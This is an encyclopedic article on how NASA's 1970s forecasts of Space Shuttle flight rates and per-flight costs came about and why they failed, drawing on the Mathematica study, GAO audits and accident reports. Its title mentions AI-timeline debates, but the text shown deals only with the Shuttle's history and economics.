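# The Space Shuttle's flight-rate and cost forecasts, and their use in debates about AI timelines

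## What the Space Shuttle was and what was promised for it

The Space Shuttle was a crewed, partly reusable spacecraft that NASA, the American civil space agency, flew from 1981 to 2011. It took off upright, carried people and cargo into low orbit around the Earth, and glided home to a runway. When President Richard Nixon approved it in January 1972, NASA expected a small fleet to make up to 50 flights a year and replace nearly every other American launcher, for roughly $10 million a flight or less. The fleet never made more than nine flights in a calendar year, and each one cost several times the forecast even after allowing for inflation. People now cite the episode in debates over how far to trust forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence.

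### The vehicle

The Shuttle had three main parts. The orbiter was a delta-winged craft with a crew cabin, three main engines and a cargo hold called the payload bay, which was 60 feet long and 15 feet wide. The external tank, attached to the orbiter's underside, held liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen for the engines. Two solid rocket boosters flanked the tank and gave most of the thrust at lift-off. They burned for about two minutes and came down by parachute in the ocean, where ships recovered their steel casings to be refilled with solid propellant. The tank broke up as it fell back into the atmosphere, so each flight needed a new one. The orbiter returned intact, with its engines and heat-resistant tiles, and technicians prepared it to fly again.

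After the loss of the orbiter Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that the Shuttle was the first reusable spacecraft, the first with wings and the first with a reusable heat shield. But it differed from the vehicle NASA had set out to build.

### Why NASA needed an economic case

NASA originally wanted the Shuttle to ferry crews and supplies between Earth and orbit. Its plan for the years after Apollo began with a 12-person space station by 1975. Stations for 50 and then 100 people would follow, then outposts around and on the Moon, and eventually an expedition to Mars. Supporting these projects would require frequent flights, which would justify building a reusable vehicle.

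Some people hoped that such a ferry would cost far less to run than existing rockets. George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, told a symposium in October 1969 that the goal was to cut the cost of reaching orbit from $1,000 a pound on the Saturn V Moon rocket to between $20 and $50. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer 1999), a history published by NASA, converts this to between $1 million and $2.5 million a flight, compared with $185 million for a Saturn V. In mid-1970, Max Hunter of the aerospace firm Lockheed proposed that 95 flights a year would bring the cost down to about $350,000 a flight, or $7 a pound. Hunter added that at $5 a pound, the Hilton family would build a hotel in orbit. Francis Clauser, who chaired engineering at the California Institute of Technology, expected that the average citizen would be able to afford a trip to the Moon in the 1970s.

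The optimism had some basis in experience. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane, made 198 powered flights between 1959 and 1968. Its crews cut the turnaround time, the time needed to ready a returned craft for its next launch, to as little as six working days. Test engines from the Apollo era had run for hours without an overhaul. But the X-15 never approached orbital speed, and the Shuttle's engines would have to work at more than three times the pressure of Apollo's.

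Nixon rejected the stations and the Mars plan with little hesitation and wanted NASA's budget cut. The Shuttle was then the only human spaceflight programme the agency could hope to start, and it had lost the stations it was meant to serve. Staff at the White House's Office of Management and Budget doubted that human spaceflight was worth its cost. NASA therefore began to argue that if one reusable vehicle launched every American scientific, commercial and military payload, the country could stop buying expendable launchers, which fly only once, and could build and maintain its satellites more cheaply. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board puts the combined traffic at 50 flights a year, enough to justify the investment "at least on paper". Without military payloads, the flight rate would drop, reducing the savings.

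### The bargain over the design

The Department of Defense had its own rockets, so NASA had to offer a vehicle that suited it. The Air Force wanted the 60-foot bay and the power to lift 40,000 pounds into an orbit over the poles, equivalent to about 65,000 pounds into an easier eastward orbit. It also wanted the orbiter to be able to launch from the West Coast, circle the Earth once and land where it had started. During that circuit the Earth's rotation carries the runway some 1,100 miles east, so the orbiter would have to steer that far sideways on its way down. This ability, called cross-range, required large delta wings and heavier heat protection.

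In October 1971 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, that the military's cross-range requirement might be artificial, and the two agreed that its payload weight requirement was somewhat arbitrary. Heppenheimer shows that NASA's engineers had meanwhile found their own reasons to keep the delta wing, which made heating easier to predict and gave a crew in trouble more chances to get home.

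Budget limits changed the design more than Air Force requirements did. In May 1971 the budget office told NASA to expect a total budget of no more than about $3.2 billion a year, which left about $1 billion a year for the Shuttle, or $5 billion over five years. NASA's preferred design had two crewed, winged stages that would both fly back to a runway. The lower stage was larger than a Boeing 747. Analysts expected development to cost nearly $10 billion, with more than $2 billion in the peak year.

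The first big saving came from moving propellant out of the orbiter. Liquid hydrogen makes up only a seventh of the propellant's weight but almost three-quarters of its volume, so carrying it in throwaway tanks outside the orbiter allows both the orbiter and its booster to be much smaller. According to Heppenheimer, the contractor Grumman estimated that this change would cut development costs from $7.8 billion to $6.5 billion. Grumman also expected the cost per flight to fall from $4.29 million to $4.22 million, because other savings would outweigh the $740,000 for new tanks. Designers soon moved the oxygen outside as well.

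That autumn, Mathematica, a consulting firm NASA had hired to study the Shuttle's economics, argued that NASA should accept a cost of up to $10 million per flight to reduce development costs further. It estimated that the Shuttle would still be cheaper than expendable launchers on all but five per cent of its planned missions. NASA gave up the idea of a winged, piloted booster and turned to simpler boosters that would parachute into the sea.

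### The decision of January 1972

The budget office was still not satisfied. In December 1971 it proposed a smaller Shuttle, with a bay of 10 by 30 feet and a 30,000-pound payload, and an expendable Titan III rocket for the few largest satellites. It also warned Nixon that NASA's development estimates might be about 50 per cent too low. NASA replied that the small Shuttle would cost $4.7 billion to develop and $6.6 million a flight, and the full-sized one $5.5 billion and $7.7 million. On 3 January 1972 George Shultz, the director of the budget office, overrode his own staff and chose the full-sized one. Nixon announced the programme two days later.

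According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, political considerations persuaded Nixon more than the cost-benefit case did. He saw the value of aerospace jobs in key states in an election year, and accepted Fletcher's argument that the United States could not leave human spaceflight to others. The recollections that Heppenheimer collects support this. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy chief, recalled that unemployment in the "battleground states" was a very important consideration, and Fletcher had promised the White House 24,000 direct jobs by the end of 1973. At a meeting with Fletcher on 5 January, Nixon asked whether the Shuttle was a good investment, agreed that it was because it promised a tenfold cut in the cost of space flight, and then said that the nation would have to do it anyway.

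The board writes that Nixon "ignored" the cost projections, which slightly overstates the case. Shultz, whose advice Nixon took, had spent many hours on the economic studies, according to a senior NASA official, and had telephoned Mathematica's founder to check them. The forecast therefore mattered mostly to Nixon's advisers rather than to Nixon himself.

NASA still had to choose a booster, and its estimates were climbing. The budget office had set a limit of $5.5 billion for development, and by March the design behind the January decision no longer fitted. Heppenheimer reproduces the budget office's comparison, which makes up all but the first row here:

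| Date of estimate | Design | Development | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1971 | Two winged stages, fully reusable | $9.92 billion | $4.6 million |
| 3 January 1972 | External tank, liquid-fuelled booster without pumps | $5.5 billion | $7.7 million |
| March 1972 | The same design, revised estimate | $6.21 billion | $9.3 million |
| March 1972 | External tank, liquid-fuelled booster with pumps | $5.88 billion | $8.6 million |
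| March 1972 | External tank, solid boosters | $5.15 billion | $10.4 million |

Only the solid boosters came in under the limit. They cost the least to develop, because the Air Force already flew smaller ones, but they were the most expensive option to fly. No one had recovered and reused a large solid booster before, and no crew had ridden on one.

### The promises of 1972

NASA made its case to the public in a February fact sheet, *Space Shuttle* (1972). It expected each orbiter to last for 100 missions. It planned crewed test flights in orbit in 1978 and expected the full system to be operating before 1980. It estimated that development would cost $5.5 billion.

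NASA was vaguer about the flight rate than later retellings suggest. The main text of the fact sheet gives 30 to 40 missions a year. An appendix on economics assumes some 500 missions over 12 years, "less than 50" a year, with the warning that this list of flights "is not a plan". By 15 March the list had grown to 581 flights over the same 12 years, or 48 a year, according to *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). That is the nearest official basis for the familiar "50 a year" or "once a week". GAO also points out that the $5.15 billion for development was only part of the cost. More orbiters, launch sites and a small rocket stage to move satellites to higher orbits brought the total one-time cost to $8.1 billion.

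Some accounts of the Shuttle give the promised price as $7.7 million a flight and others as about $10.5 million, because they refer to different designs, as the table shows. The lower price is for the January design with liquid-fuelled boosters, and the higher one is the March estimate of $10.4 million for the solid boosters that NASA actually built. NASA's February fact sheet had already listed $7.7 million a flight with a liquid-fuelled booster and $10 million to $13 million with a solid one. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's leaders offered the White House a $5.15 billion Shuttle that would fly for $7.7 million, but no design in the budget office's comparison had both numbers.

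### Marginal cost, average cost and constant dollars

None of these prices per flight includes development or the purchase of the fleet. The $4.6 million figure from May 1971 was a marginal cost, which is what one more flight adds to the year's spending once the system is running routinely. An average cost per flight, by contrast, is total spending over a stated period divided by the number of flights in it, and it can include or exclude development.

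In 1972 NASA's advertised price was already far below the average cost implied by its own estimates. NASA advertised about $160 for each pound in orbit, which is roughly $10.4 million a flight divided by a full load of 65,000 pounds. GAO calculated $3,500 a pound by dividing the whole cost of the launch system to 1990, $16.1 billion, by the 4.6 million pounds that NASA planned to launch. GAO's figure was higher because it included $8.1 billion of non-recurring cost and because the planned payloads would fill on average only about 12 per cent of the Shuttle's capacity. Spread over the 581 planned flights, the same $16.1 billion averages nearly $28 million a flight, almost three times the advertised price. Flying fewer missions would raise the average, because the fixed spending would be divided among fewer flights.

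Marginal cost is the right measure for deciding whether to add or drop a single flight, while average cost is better for judging the programme as a whole. GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) gives NASA's own figures for fiscal year 1993 as $44.4 million per flight for marginal cost and $413.5 million for average cost. The average excluded about $30 billion of past development spending. GAO accepted marginal cost for missions that used the Shuttle only occasionally, but objected when NASA wanted to apply it to a planned space station that would use the Shuttle regularly.

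Because of inflation, a dollar bought less in 1985 than in 1971, so comparing prices from different years also requires converting them into constant dollars, the dollars of a single chosen year. NASA's March 1972 estimates are in 1971 dollars, and the January figure of $7.7 million, which the budget office set beside them, almost certainly is too. A later GAO audit, *NASA Must Reconsider Operations Pricing Policy To Compensate For Cost Growth*, reports that the projected average launch cost rose from $16.1 million in June 1976 to $27.9 million in September 1980. Both sums are in 1975 dollars, so none of that 73 per cent increase is general inflation.

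The size of the cost overrun also depends on which estimate is used and whether it is adjusted for inflation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board puts the cost of a mission in the mid-1980s at more than $140 million, seven times the $7.7 million forecast after adjusting for inflation. Without the adjustment, the multiple would be 18. The adjusted multiple is about five when measured against $10.4 million, the estimate for the Shuttle that NASA went on to build.

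## How an assumed flight rate became a forecast of savings

NASA's economic case rested on a calculation by its consultants at Mathematica. The work was led by the economists Klaus Heiss and Oskar Morgenstern, who was the firm's chairman and a founder of game theory. They gave NASA one report in May 1971 and another on 31 January 1972, a few weeks after Nixon's decision. In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) took the number of flights from government planners instead of predicting it themselves. They varied that number and calculated what the Shuttle would save if all those flights took place.

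### From a list of missions to a sum of money

The calculation began with a mission model, a list of the flights that planners assume the country will need over a given period. For the *Integrated Operations/Payloads/Fleet Analysis Final Report* (1971), Aerospace Corporation engineers then looked for the cheapest way to carry out each mission with existing expendable launchers, with a proposed new family of expendables based on the Titan III, and with the Shuttle and a space tug. The tug, a reusable rocket stage carried in the payload bay, would take satellites to higher orbits and bring old ones back.

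NASA planned to bring satellites back to Earth, refurbish them and launch them again. Heiss and Morgenstern expected refurbishment to cost 39 per cent of the price of a new satellite, and tested values from 30 to 50 per cent. For an earlier, fully reusable Shuttle, the Aerospace Corporation had estimated that reuse would cut the number of new payloads from 632 to 240. There was little evidence for the payload costs. Lockheed had designed low-cost versions of three satellites, but one did not fit the mission model, so the engineers used the other two as a guide to redesign and refurbishment costs across the list of payloads.

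Heiss and Morgenstern then discounted each year's costs at 10 per cent, the rate the White House budget office recommended. Discounting makes a project like the Shuttle look less worthwhile, because the heavy spending comes first and the savings come later. At 10 per cent, a dollar saved in 1990 is worth only 16 cents in 1971.

Heiss and Morgenstern expressed the result as an "allowable non-recurring cost", the most that the government could spend on the one-time costs of development, orbiters and launch sites and still recover through later savings at the chosen discount rate. With 514 flights between 1979 and 1990, the allowable cost was $10.2 billion in 1970 dollars. With 624 flights, which included some military missions left out of the smaller model, it was $13.9 billion. The expected cost was $7.5 billion, including five orbiters, the tug and two launch sites. Since this was below the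 allowable cost in both cases, they concluded that developing the Shuttle was "economically justified".

The same comparison gives the break-even flight rate. Savings are roughly proportional to the number of flights, so if 514 flights would justify $10.2 billion of one-time spending, justifying $7.5 billion would take about 380 flights, or just over 31 a year. Heiss and Morgenstern's fuller calculation gave about 30 a year for the smaller mission model and 25 for the larger one. The fleet flew nine times in its busiest year, far below both rates.

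They also gave margins of error. For the 514-flight model, the standard deviation was a little under $1 billion for both the benefit and the cost. But these margins assumed a fixed number of flights, so they did not allow for the chance that the flights would never happen. For the 1972 report, they examined totals from 400 to 650 flights, all above the break-even range of 300 to 360.

Their main comparison assumed that the country would carry out the same missions whichever launcher it chose. They considered this conservative because it gave the Shuttle no credit for new uses that cheaper launches might encourage. However, the assumption was conservative only if the government would have paid to launch all of those missions on expendable rockets. If it would have dropped a mission as too expensive, the forecast saving on that mission was not real.

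### The yearly rates behind the totals

The mission models did not all cover the same years, so yearly averages are easier to compare than totals.

| Mission model | Flights | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiss and Morgenstern, May 1971 | 736 | 1978–1990 | 57 |
| Heiss and Morgenstern, January 1972, without some military missions | 514 | 1979–1990 | 43 |
| Heiss and Morgenstern, January 1972, with those missions | 624 | 1979–1990 | 52 |
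| NASA, March 1972 | 581 | 1979–1990 | 48 |
| NASA, April 1973 | 779 | to 1991 | 60, if flights began in 1979 |

The average flight rates don't show the gradual start. In its 1971 analysis, the Aerospace Corporation allowed at most 14 flights in 1979, 36 in 1980 and 50 in 1981. With a build-up like that, later years would need more flights than the average.

Heiss and Morgenstern justified these rates by pointing to launches in the 1960s. On their chart of savings, they marked the average American launch rate for 1964 to 1969 as equivalent to 51 Shuttle flights a year, although their text gives 61. They put the Soviet rate at 65. They called it a "conservative belief" that the activity of the 1960s, excluding Apollo, would at least continue. The Aerospace Corporation also noted that its planned payload launch rate for 1982 to 1990 was slightly below the American rate in a comparable part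 of the 1960s.

The launch rate of the 1960s had depended on generous budgets and short-lived satellites, and neither was certain to continue. NASA had extended recent spending trends and projected that the country's space budget would fall from about $3.9 billion in 1971 to $2.0 billion in 1980. Heiss and Morgenstern thought this "very unrealistic" and instead built a 28-equation model of the American economy. In its middle case, spending rose to $4.1 billion by 1980. The Aerospace Corporation assumed that an uncrewed satellite would last three years on average, but GAO pointed out in 1973 that satellites had recently become much more reliable. Longer-lasting satellites would need replacing less often, which would reduce the demand for launches.

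### Savings on satellites rather than launches

Heiss and Morgenstern published yearly costs for the 514-flight model. Added up to 1990, before discounting, they come to the following sums in billions of 1970 dollars:

| Cost | Existing expendables | New expendables | Shuttle and tug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and buying the launch system | 1.6 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Launches | 10.6 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Developing payloads | 11.0 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
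| Building, refurbishing and operating payloads | 18.8 | 18.4 | 12.7 |
| Total | 42.0 | 39.7 | 34.7 |

Compared with existing expendable rockets, the Shuttle was forecast to save $5.8 billion on launches and cost $5.8 billion more to develop and buy. The launch savings would therefore only just cover the extra investment, even before discounting, and practically all of the $7.3 billion net saving would come from payloads. Compared with the new expendable rockets, the Shuttle would save $4.0 billion on launches but cost $5.5 billion more to develop and buy.

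The economists openly named the reuse, refurbishment and updating of satellites as the Shuttle's main economic potential, but NASA's advertised price of $160 a pound was for launches alone.

The same figures show why cheap launches could not fill the schedule by themselves. The Shuttle plan included $22.5 billion for payloads and $4.8 billion for launches, so NASA and its customers would have needed most of the money even if the launches had been free.

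### The audit of 1973

Senator Walter Mondale asked GAO to review NASA's March 1972 claim that 581 Shuttle flights would cost $5.2 billion less than the same programme on existing expendable rockets. On 27 April 1973, with the audit well under way, NASA increased the number of flights in its mission model by a third, to 779, and tripled the claimed saving, to $16.0 billion. GAO had no time to check the new figures before it published its findings in June.

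The types of mission had changed as well as the number. About a third of the new flights were "sorties", in which a crew would take experiments into orbit, complete the work there and bring everything home. Expendable launchers could not do this, so the alternative plan still needed a space station. NASA now expected to save $19.9 billion on payloads and only $0.3 billion on transport, before subtracting $4.2 billion in extra development and other costs.

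One of the nine issues GAO raised with the earlier estimate was the number of orbiters, each of which would cost about $250 million. NASA planned to buy five and said that three could fly all 581 missions if staff worked two shifts, five days a week. A draft Air Force memorandum suggested that the country might need eight. NASA also assumed that it would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. GAO calculated that the programme would lose one or two orbiters at the loss rates of airliners or the X-15, and about 12 at that of the F-111 military jet. It considered none of these a close match, but thought NASA might be optimistic.

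The labour estimates also looked low. NASA expected to launch the Shuttle with fewer people than the smaller, uncrewed Titan IIIC required, and to maintain it with about as many as the Air Force needed for its C-5A cargo aircraft. A Titan IIIC and a C-5A each cost less than half as much as a Shuttle. NASA replied that the comparison might contain errors, but GAO could not get an adequate explanation of them.

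Every flight would use up an external tank, so a small error in the tank's estimated price would be repeated across hundreds of flights. GAO warned that the tank could cost up to twice NASA's estimate if the design changed and the planned manufacturing savings did not happen. NASA thought it had probably overstated the price.

NASA had also used its design goal for reliability, 99.5 per cent, as the average for the whole programme. The success rate of the Gemini and Apollo programmes had been below 95 per cent, counting aborted missions as failures. GAO suggested that the Shuttle might start at 90 per cent and average 97, the figure NASA used for expendables. The widest gap was in the cost of launch-range support, which was $1.7 billion for the expendables and less than $0.3 billion for the Shuttle. NASA attributed part of this difference to the crew, who would take over safety work that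 ground staff did for other rockets.

Some corrections favored the Shuttle. GAO found that NASA had left out about $200 million in bulk discounts and had wrongly included $100 million it had already spent. NASA also argued that the new expendables would need about $1 billion more for development, partly for a vehicle to carry crews.

### What discounting did to the case

GAO then accepted NASA's March 1972 estimates for the sake of argument and discounted them at 10 per cent. The results are in billions of 1971 dollars:

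| Costs counted | Existing expendables | New expendables | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1990, before discounting | 51.0 | 48.1 | 44.5 |
| To 1990, discounted | 14.2 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| To 2000, discounted | 17.8 | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| To 2020, discounted | 19.7 | 18.5 | 18.1 |

Before discounting, the Shuttle is $6.5 billion cheaper than existing expendables by 1990. After discounting, it is $0.2 billion more expensive, because the investment comes early and the savings come late. To extend the comparison, NASA assumed that after 1990 the space programme would cost $2.6 billion a year with the Shuttle and $3.9 billion with existing expendables. On that assumption, the Shuttle becomes cheaper overall than existing expendables in the 1990s, but not cheaper than new expendables until after 2000. By 2020 it is $0.4 billion, or about 2 per cent, cheaper than new expendables. GAO doubted that anyone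 could project constant savings so far beyond the last planned mission.

Heiss and Morgenstern had used the same 10 per cent discount rate and reached a much more favourable result. Part of the difference comes from how they presented their figures. Their totals of $10.2 billion and $7.5 billion were undiscounted, so the $2.7 billion gap overstates the gain in present value. If their yearly costs are discounted to 1972 and counted only through 1990, the Shuttle's advantage is about $1.1 billion over existing expendable rockets and only $0.3 billion over new ones.

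The time horizon probably explains some of the rest. Scaling up the Shuttle's investment until that $1.1 billion advantage disappears gives an allowable sum of about $9.3 billion. Heiss and Morgenstern may have counted some savings after 1990 to reach $10.2 billion. They did object to stopping at 1990, because their model wound down in its last years, with no satellites being refurbished for later use.

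By March 1972 NASA had also raised its estimate of the one-time cost to $8.1 billion, and the undiscounted saving to 1990 was smaller in GAO's figures than in Mathematica's.

The choice of what to compare the Shuttle with mattered just as much. In their chapter on method, Heiss and Morgenstern wrote that analysts should measure a project's benefit against the next most efficient alternative. In their tables, that alternative was the new family of expendable rockets. NASA had spent only about one and a half person-years studying these rockets and did not consider them a realistic option.

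At a 10 per cent discount rate, the estimated costs of the Shuttle and its alternatives differed by about $1 billion or less, in totals of around $14 billion. NASA's revised missions were enough to change which came out cheaper. In figures that GAO printed but did not review, a 581-flight version of the new mission model made the Shuttle $0.7 billion cheaper than existing expendable rockets by 1990, with no increase in the number of flights.

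### A forecast or a sales case

NASA had a warning about the flight rate before Mathematica reported. *The Space Shuttle as an Element in the National Space Program* (Shaver, Dreyfuss and colleagues, 1970), a study by the research organisation RAND under an Air Force contract, compared eight possible space programmes with and without a fully reusable Shuttle. Counting only transport costs, without discounting, it found that the Shuttle would pay for itself by 1990 in only one programme, which called for a space station in 1977, a lunar base in 1983 and about 60 launches a year by the mid-1980s. Even then, the Shuttle would not break even until late 1987, and the civilian space budget would have to double by 1975. The study concluded that the Shuttle's "immediate economic justification depends on the pace" of the national space programme.

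Shaver and colleagues expected redesigned satellites to save another $150 million to $200 million a year. Their rough guess was that recovery, reuse and repair in orbit might save about as much, though the two sums would overlap. The payload savings in Mathematica's 1972 tables average more than $600 million per year of operation. The comparison is loose because the two studies assumed different missions. But by 1972 Nixon no longer backed the space stations and lunar bases that had supported RAND's one favourable case, and the argument for the shuttle depended mostly on satellite savings.

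There is good evidence that Heiss and Morgenstern were sincere. They used a demanding discount rate, cut their main mission model from 736 flights to 514 and published a break-even point that others could judge them by. They wrote that NASA had no firm and sufficiently detailed programme of missions, and called this "by far the weakest point in the entire NASA effort". They also warned against justifying the Shuttle by the flights it would make possible, and wrote that how demand would respond to launch prices still needed to be studied.

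They could fairly say that the savings were conditional on the country flying this often, and they wrote that they had left the choice of missions to NASA, the president and Congress. This is only a partial defence, because they also vouched for the flight rate. They described the 514-flight tables as a "likely, and possibly, somewhat conservative" outlook for the 1980s, and called the economic results "very strong".

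NASA's own position was less consistent. It told GAO that "the Shuttle justification in the first instance is not economics", and that it had long held this view. According to GAO, NASA had made the calculations because the budget office and others were interested in them. The budget office's staff remained unconvinced, as they had shown by warning about development costs and proposing a smaller Shuttle. Yet in May 1973 Fletcher wrote that any errors in the agency's economic models were on the side of caution. He saw no way for the Shuttle's costs to erase its savings, and he denied that the result was extremely sensitive to the missions assumed. That denial is hard to reconcile with NASA's claimed saving, which had just risen by $10.8 billion, largely because the agency had changed the mission model.

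NASA seems more likely to have made an honest calculation and then used it to sell the Shuttle than to have deliberately deceived anyone. GAO found optimism and omissions in NASA's estimates but did not accuse the agency of bad faith. It was more concerned that, as far as it could tell, Congress had never had a chance to review the planned missions in detail. It recommended that Congress decide whether those missions were a reasonable basis for planning, and have NASA recalculate the costs if they changed significantly.

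## Why the Shuttle flew so rarely and cost so much

Columbia made the first Shuttle flight on 12 April 1981, three years later than planned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites a historian who attributed one year of the delay to budget cuts, one to the main engines and one to the heat-resistant tiles. NASA spent $5.9 billion (in 1971 dollars) on design, development and initial testing, 15 per cent more than its forecast of $5.15 billion. Its forecasts of how often the Shuttle would fly and what each flight would cost were much less accurate.

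President Ronald Reagan declared the Shuttle operational in July 1982, after only four test flights. *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) lists three flights in 1982, four in 1983, five in 1984 and nine in 1985. NASA scheduled 15 for 1986 but lost the orbiter Challenger on the second launch that year. The fleet never again flew more than eight times in a calendar year. By the time the programme ended in July 2011, the Shuttle had flown 135 times, or about four and a half times a year.

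NASA lowered its target repeatedly:

| When NASA set the target | Maximum flights per year |
|---|---|
| Early 1970s | About 50 to 60 |
| 1985 | 24 |
| October 1986 | 16 |
| 1987 | 14 |
| January 1990 | 12 |
| February 1991 | 10 |

Even the reduced targets were too high. In December 1991 GAO reported that NASA had not achieved its planned flight rate in any year.

### What limited the flight rate

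The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, concluded that nine flights had strained the system in 1985 and that NASA would probably not have managed the 15 scheduled for 1986. NASA did not appear to have based the schedule on the staff, parts and facilities it had.

One limit on the flight rate was turnaround time. In 1975 NASA expected to prepare a returned orbiter for its next flight in 10 working days. By the end of 1985 this took 67 days on average, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. If each flight then lasted a week, an orbiter could fly about five times a year, and the fleet of four about 20 times. For the fleet to make 50 flights a year, each orbiter would have had to launch every 29 days.

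The Shuttle needed extensive work between flights. According to GAO, by 1991 technicians inspected the bearings and turbines in the main engines after every flight and replaced them after every third. They replaced damaged tiles and waterproofed all 24,000 or so. They then joined the orbiter to a new tank and boosters and moved it to the launch pad for more checks.

Crew training would have limited the flight rate sooner. NASA had two mission simulators, which could train crews for no more than 12 to 15 flights a year. The simulators were out of date and needed constant attention, and NASA had spread the small budget for improving them over 10 years. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the Rogers Commission that NASA would soon have had to delay launches because crews were not ready.

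NASA was also short of spare parts. It should have had 50,000 items in stock by the spring of 1986 to support 12 flights a year, but suppliers had delivered only 32,000. Budget cuts had removed $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that managers requested for orbiter logistics in October 1985. The cuts included postponing $11.2 million of purchases in 1986, which would add $32.8 million to spending over the next two years.

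Technicians made up for the shortage by taking parts from other orbiters, including 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight. This practice doubled the work on each part and risked damaging both vehicles. The shortage had not seriously delayed flights before the accident, but in the spring of 1986 all four orbiters would have been in use, leaving none to borrow from.

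Late cargo changes used up more staff time. Preparing for a flight took at least 15 months, and many steps depended on earlier ones. A major change five months before launch could increase the resources needed by about 30 per cent, yet more than a fifth of major changes came later than that. When one customer asked to delay a satellite called Westar, NASA had to make major cargo changes to four flights. NASA generally agreed to such requests and never charged the penalties it was entitled to.

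Staff worked long hours to keep up. Overtime reached almost 28 per cent in some parts of the Kennedy Space Center, and many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, a Shuttle lost liquid oxygen during a launch attempt, less than five minutes before planned lift-off. Investigators named fatigue and shift work as major contributing factors.

More money could have bought simulators and spare parts, and firmer rules could have reduced late changes. Turnaround time was harder to shorten. After the Challenger accident, NASA added inspections, and GAO found that processing averaged about 160 days, excluding each orbiter's first flight after the accident. One team met the 60-day target for the main stage of this work in 1991, but its manager said the team could not sustain that pace.

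### Two accidents and a change of policy

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, when a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters failed. All seven crew members died, and NASA did not launch another Shuttle for 32 months. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people, and flights did not resume until July 2005. The two accidents stopped flights for about five of the programme's 30 operating years.

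These interruptions explain only part of the shortfall. From 1989 to 2002, the fleet had no comparable interruption and still averaged only six flights a year.

The Challenger accident also ended the policy of launching nearly everything on the Shuttle. In August 1986 Reagan announced that the Shuttle would no longer carry commercial satellites, although NASA later allowed exceptions for national security and foreign policy. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations of the Presidential Commission* (1987) reports that the Department of Defense increased its order from 10 to 23 Titan IV rockets, each able to carry nearly as much as a Shuttle, and moved some 20 navigation satellites to a smaller rocket. By 1991, according to GAO, NASA and its customers had cancelled about 80 per cent of the payloads on the pre-accident schedule or moved them to expendable launchers.

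Forecasts made after the accident were still too high. NASA expected a fleet of four orbiters to reach 14 flights a year by 1994. The National Research Council, an independent advisory body, put the sustainable rate at 11 to 13. GAO came closer in 1991 by using NASA's recent delays. Processing had taken an average of 45 days longer than planned, and GAO calculated that NASA could manage only seven or eight flights a year if that continued. The fleet flew seven or eight times each year from 1992 to 1997.

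After the loss of Columbia, NASA had fewer orbiters and fewer missions for them to fly. President George W. Bush decided in 2004 that the Shuttle would fly again only to finish building the International Space Station (Zapata, *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, 2017). The Shuttle averaged two and a half flights a year from 2003 to 2010.

### The missing customers

Even if NASA could have flown the Shuttle 50 times a year, it would not have had enough cargo. The Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986) converted launches of all kinds into equivalent Shuttle flights, each carrying 50,000 pounds. It estimated that the market traditionally served by American launchers averaged about 7.5 such flights a year from 1970 to 1985, excluding Apollo. The total for 1985 was just over 12.

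In 1979 NASA forecast 44 equivalent flights for 1985. It reduced the forecast to 39 in 1980, 22 in 1983 and 14 in early 1985, partly because it expected the Shuttle to be able to carry less. But the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) noted that in 1983 customers still had time to buy expendable rockets for 1985. If the demand had been real, launches on those rockets should have made up for the Shuttle flights cut from the forecast.

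The CBO gave several reasons for these errors. Customers underestimated the technical and financial obstacles to their plans. The Department of Defense assumed that its satellites would wear out much sooner than they did. NASA assumed that it would fill whatever capacity it planned, although Congress regularly approved less money than those plans required.

Heiss and Morgenstern's comparison with the 1960s may have overstated the American launch rate, which they put at the equivalent of 51 Shuttle flights a year. The country launched an average of just over 50 rockets a year between 1962 and 1969, so they seem to have counted each rocket as roughly one Shuttle flight. The CBO counted a Delta rocket as about a fifth of a Shuttle flight, an Atlas Centaur as a third and a Titan III as between a half and 0.7. If the average rocket carried a third of a Shuttle load, 50 launches would fill only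 about 17 Shuttle flights. The Shuttle would have needed more flights than that, because satellites bound for different orbits cannot always travel together.

The Shuttle had 44 commercial orders outstanding at the end of 1985, but NASA was charging much less than the average cost of a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board puts the price at $42 million a launch and the cost at more than three times as much. In Senate testimony, Hanushek (1985), the CBO's deputy director, gave the price as $38 million plus fees for facilities and insurance, in 1982 dollars. In his testimony, $42 million was instead the CBO's estimate of marginal cost. NASA had set a higher price of $71 million for 1986 to 1988, but this would not cover all the system's costs either.

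Charging only the marginal cost can make sense when a system has unused capacity, because each extra customer covers the spending it adds. But orders at that price don't show that customers would pay enough to cover the cost of the whole system. At 24 flights a year, recovering all costs, including development, would have required charging $150 million a flight. Hanushek expected that price to drive away all commercial and foreign payloads except specialised ones. Losing those customers would raise the cost per flight to $186 million at 18 flights a year and $258 million at 12.

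The government covered the difference between NASA's fixed prices and the cost of the flights. In 1982 GAO estimated that these prices would subsidise other users by $1.2 billion (in 1975 dollars) through 1985. Even with these subsidies, the launch market remained far smaller than NASA had forecast.

### How fixed costs raised the price of a flight

NASA had to pay for most of its staff, buildings and equipment however often the Shuttle flew. The average operating cost of a flight is therefore:

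average cost = yearly fixed cost ÷ number of flights + marginal cost

The NASA figures that GAO published for fiscal year 1993 were $44.4 million marginal and $413.5 million average. If that average assumed eight flights, operations cost about $3.31 billion for the year, of which $2.95 billion was fixed. Holding both the fixed cost and the marginal cost steady gives these results in 1993 dollars:

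| Flights per year | Fixed cost per flight | Marginal cost | Average cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $591 million | $44 million | $635 million |
| 9 | $328 million | $44 million | $373 million |
| 24 | $123 million | $44 million | $167 million |
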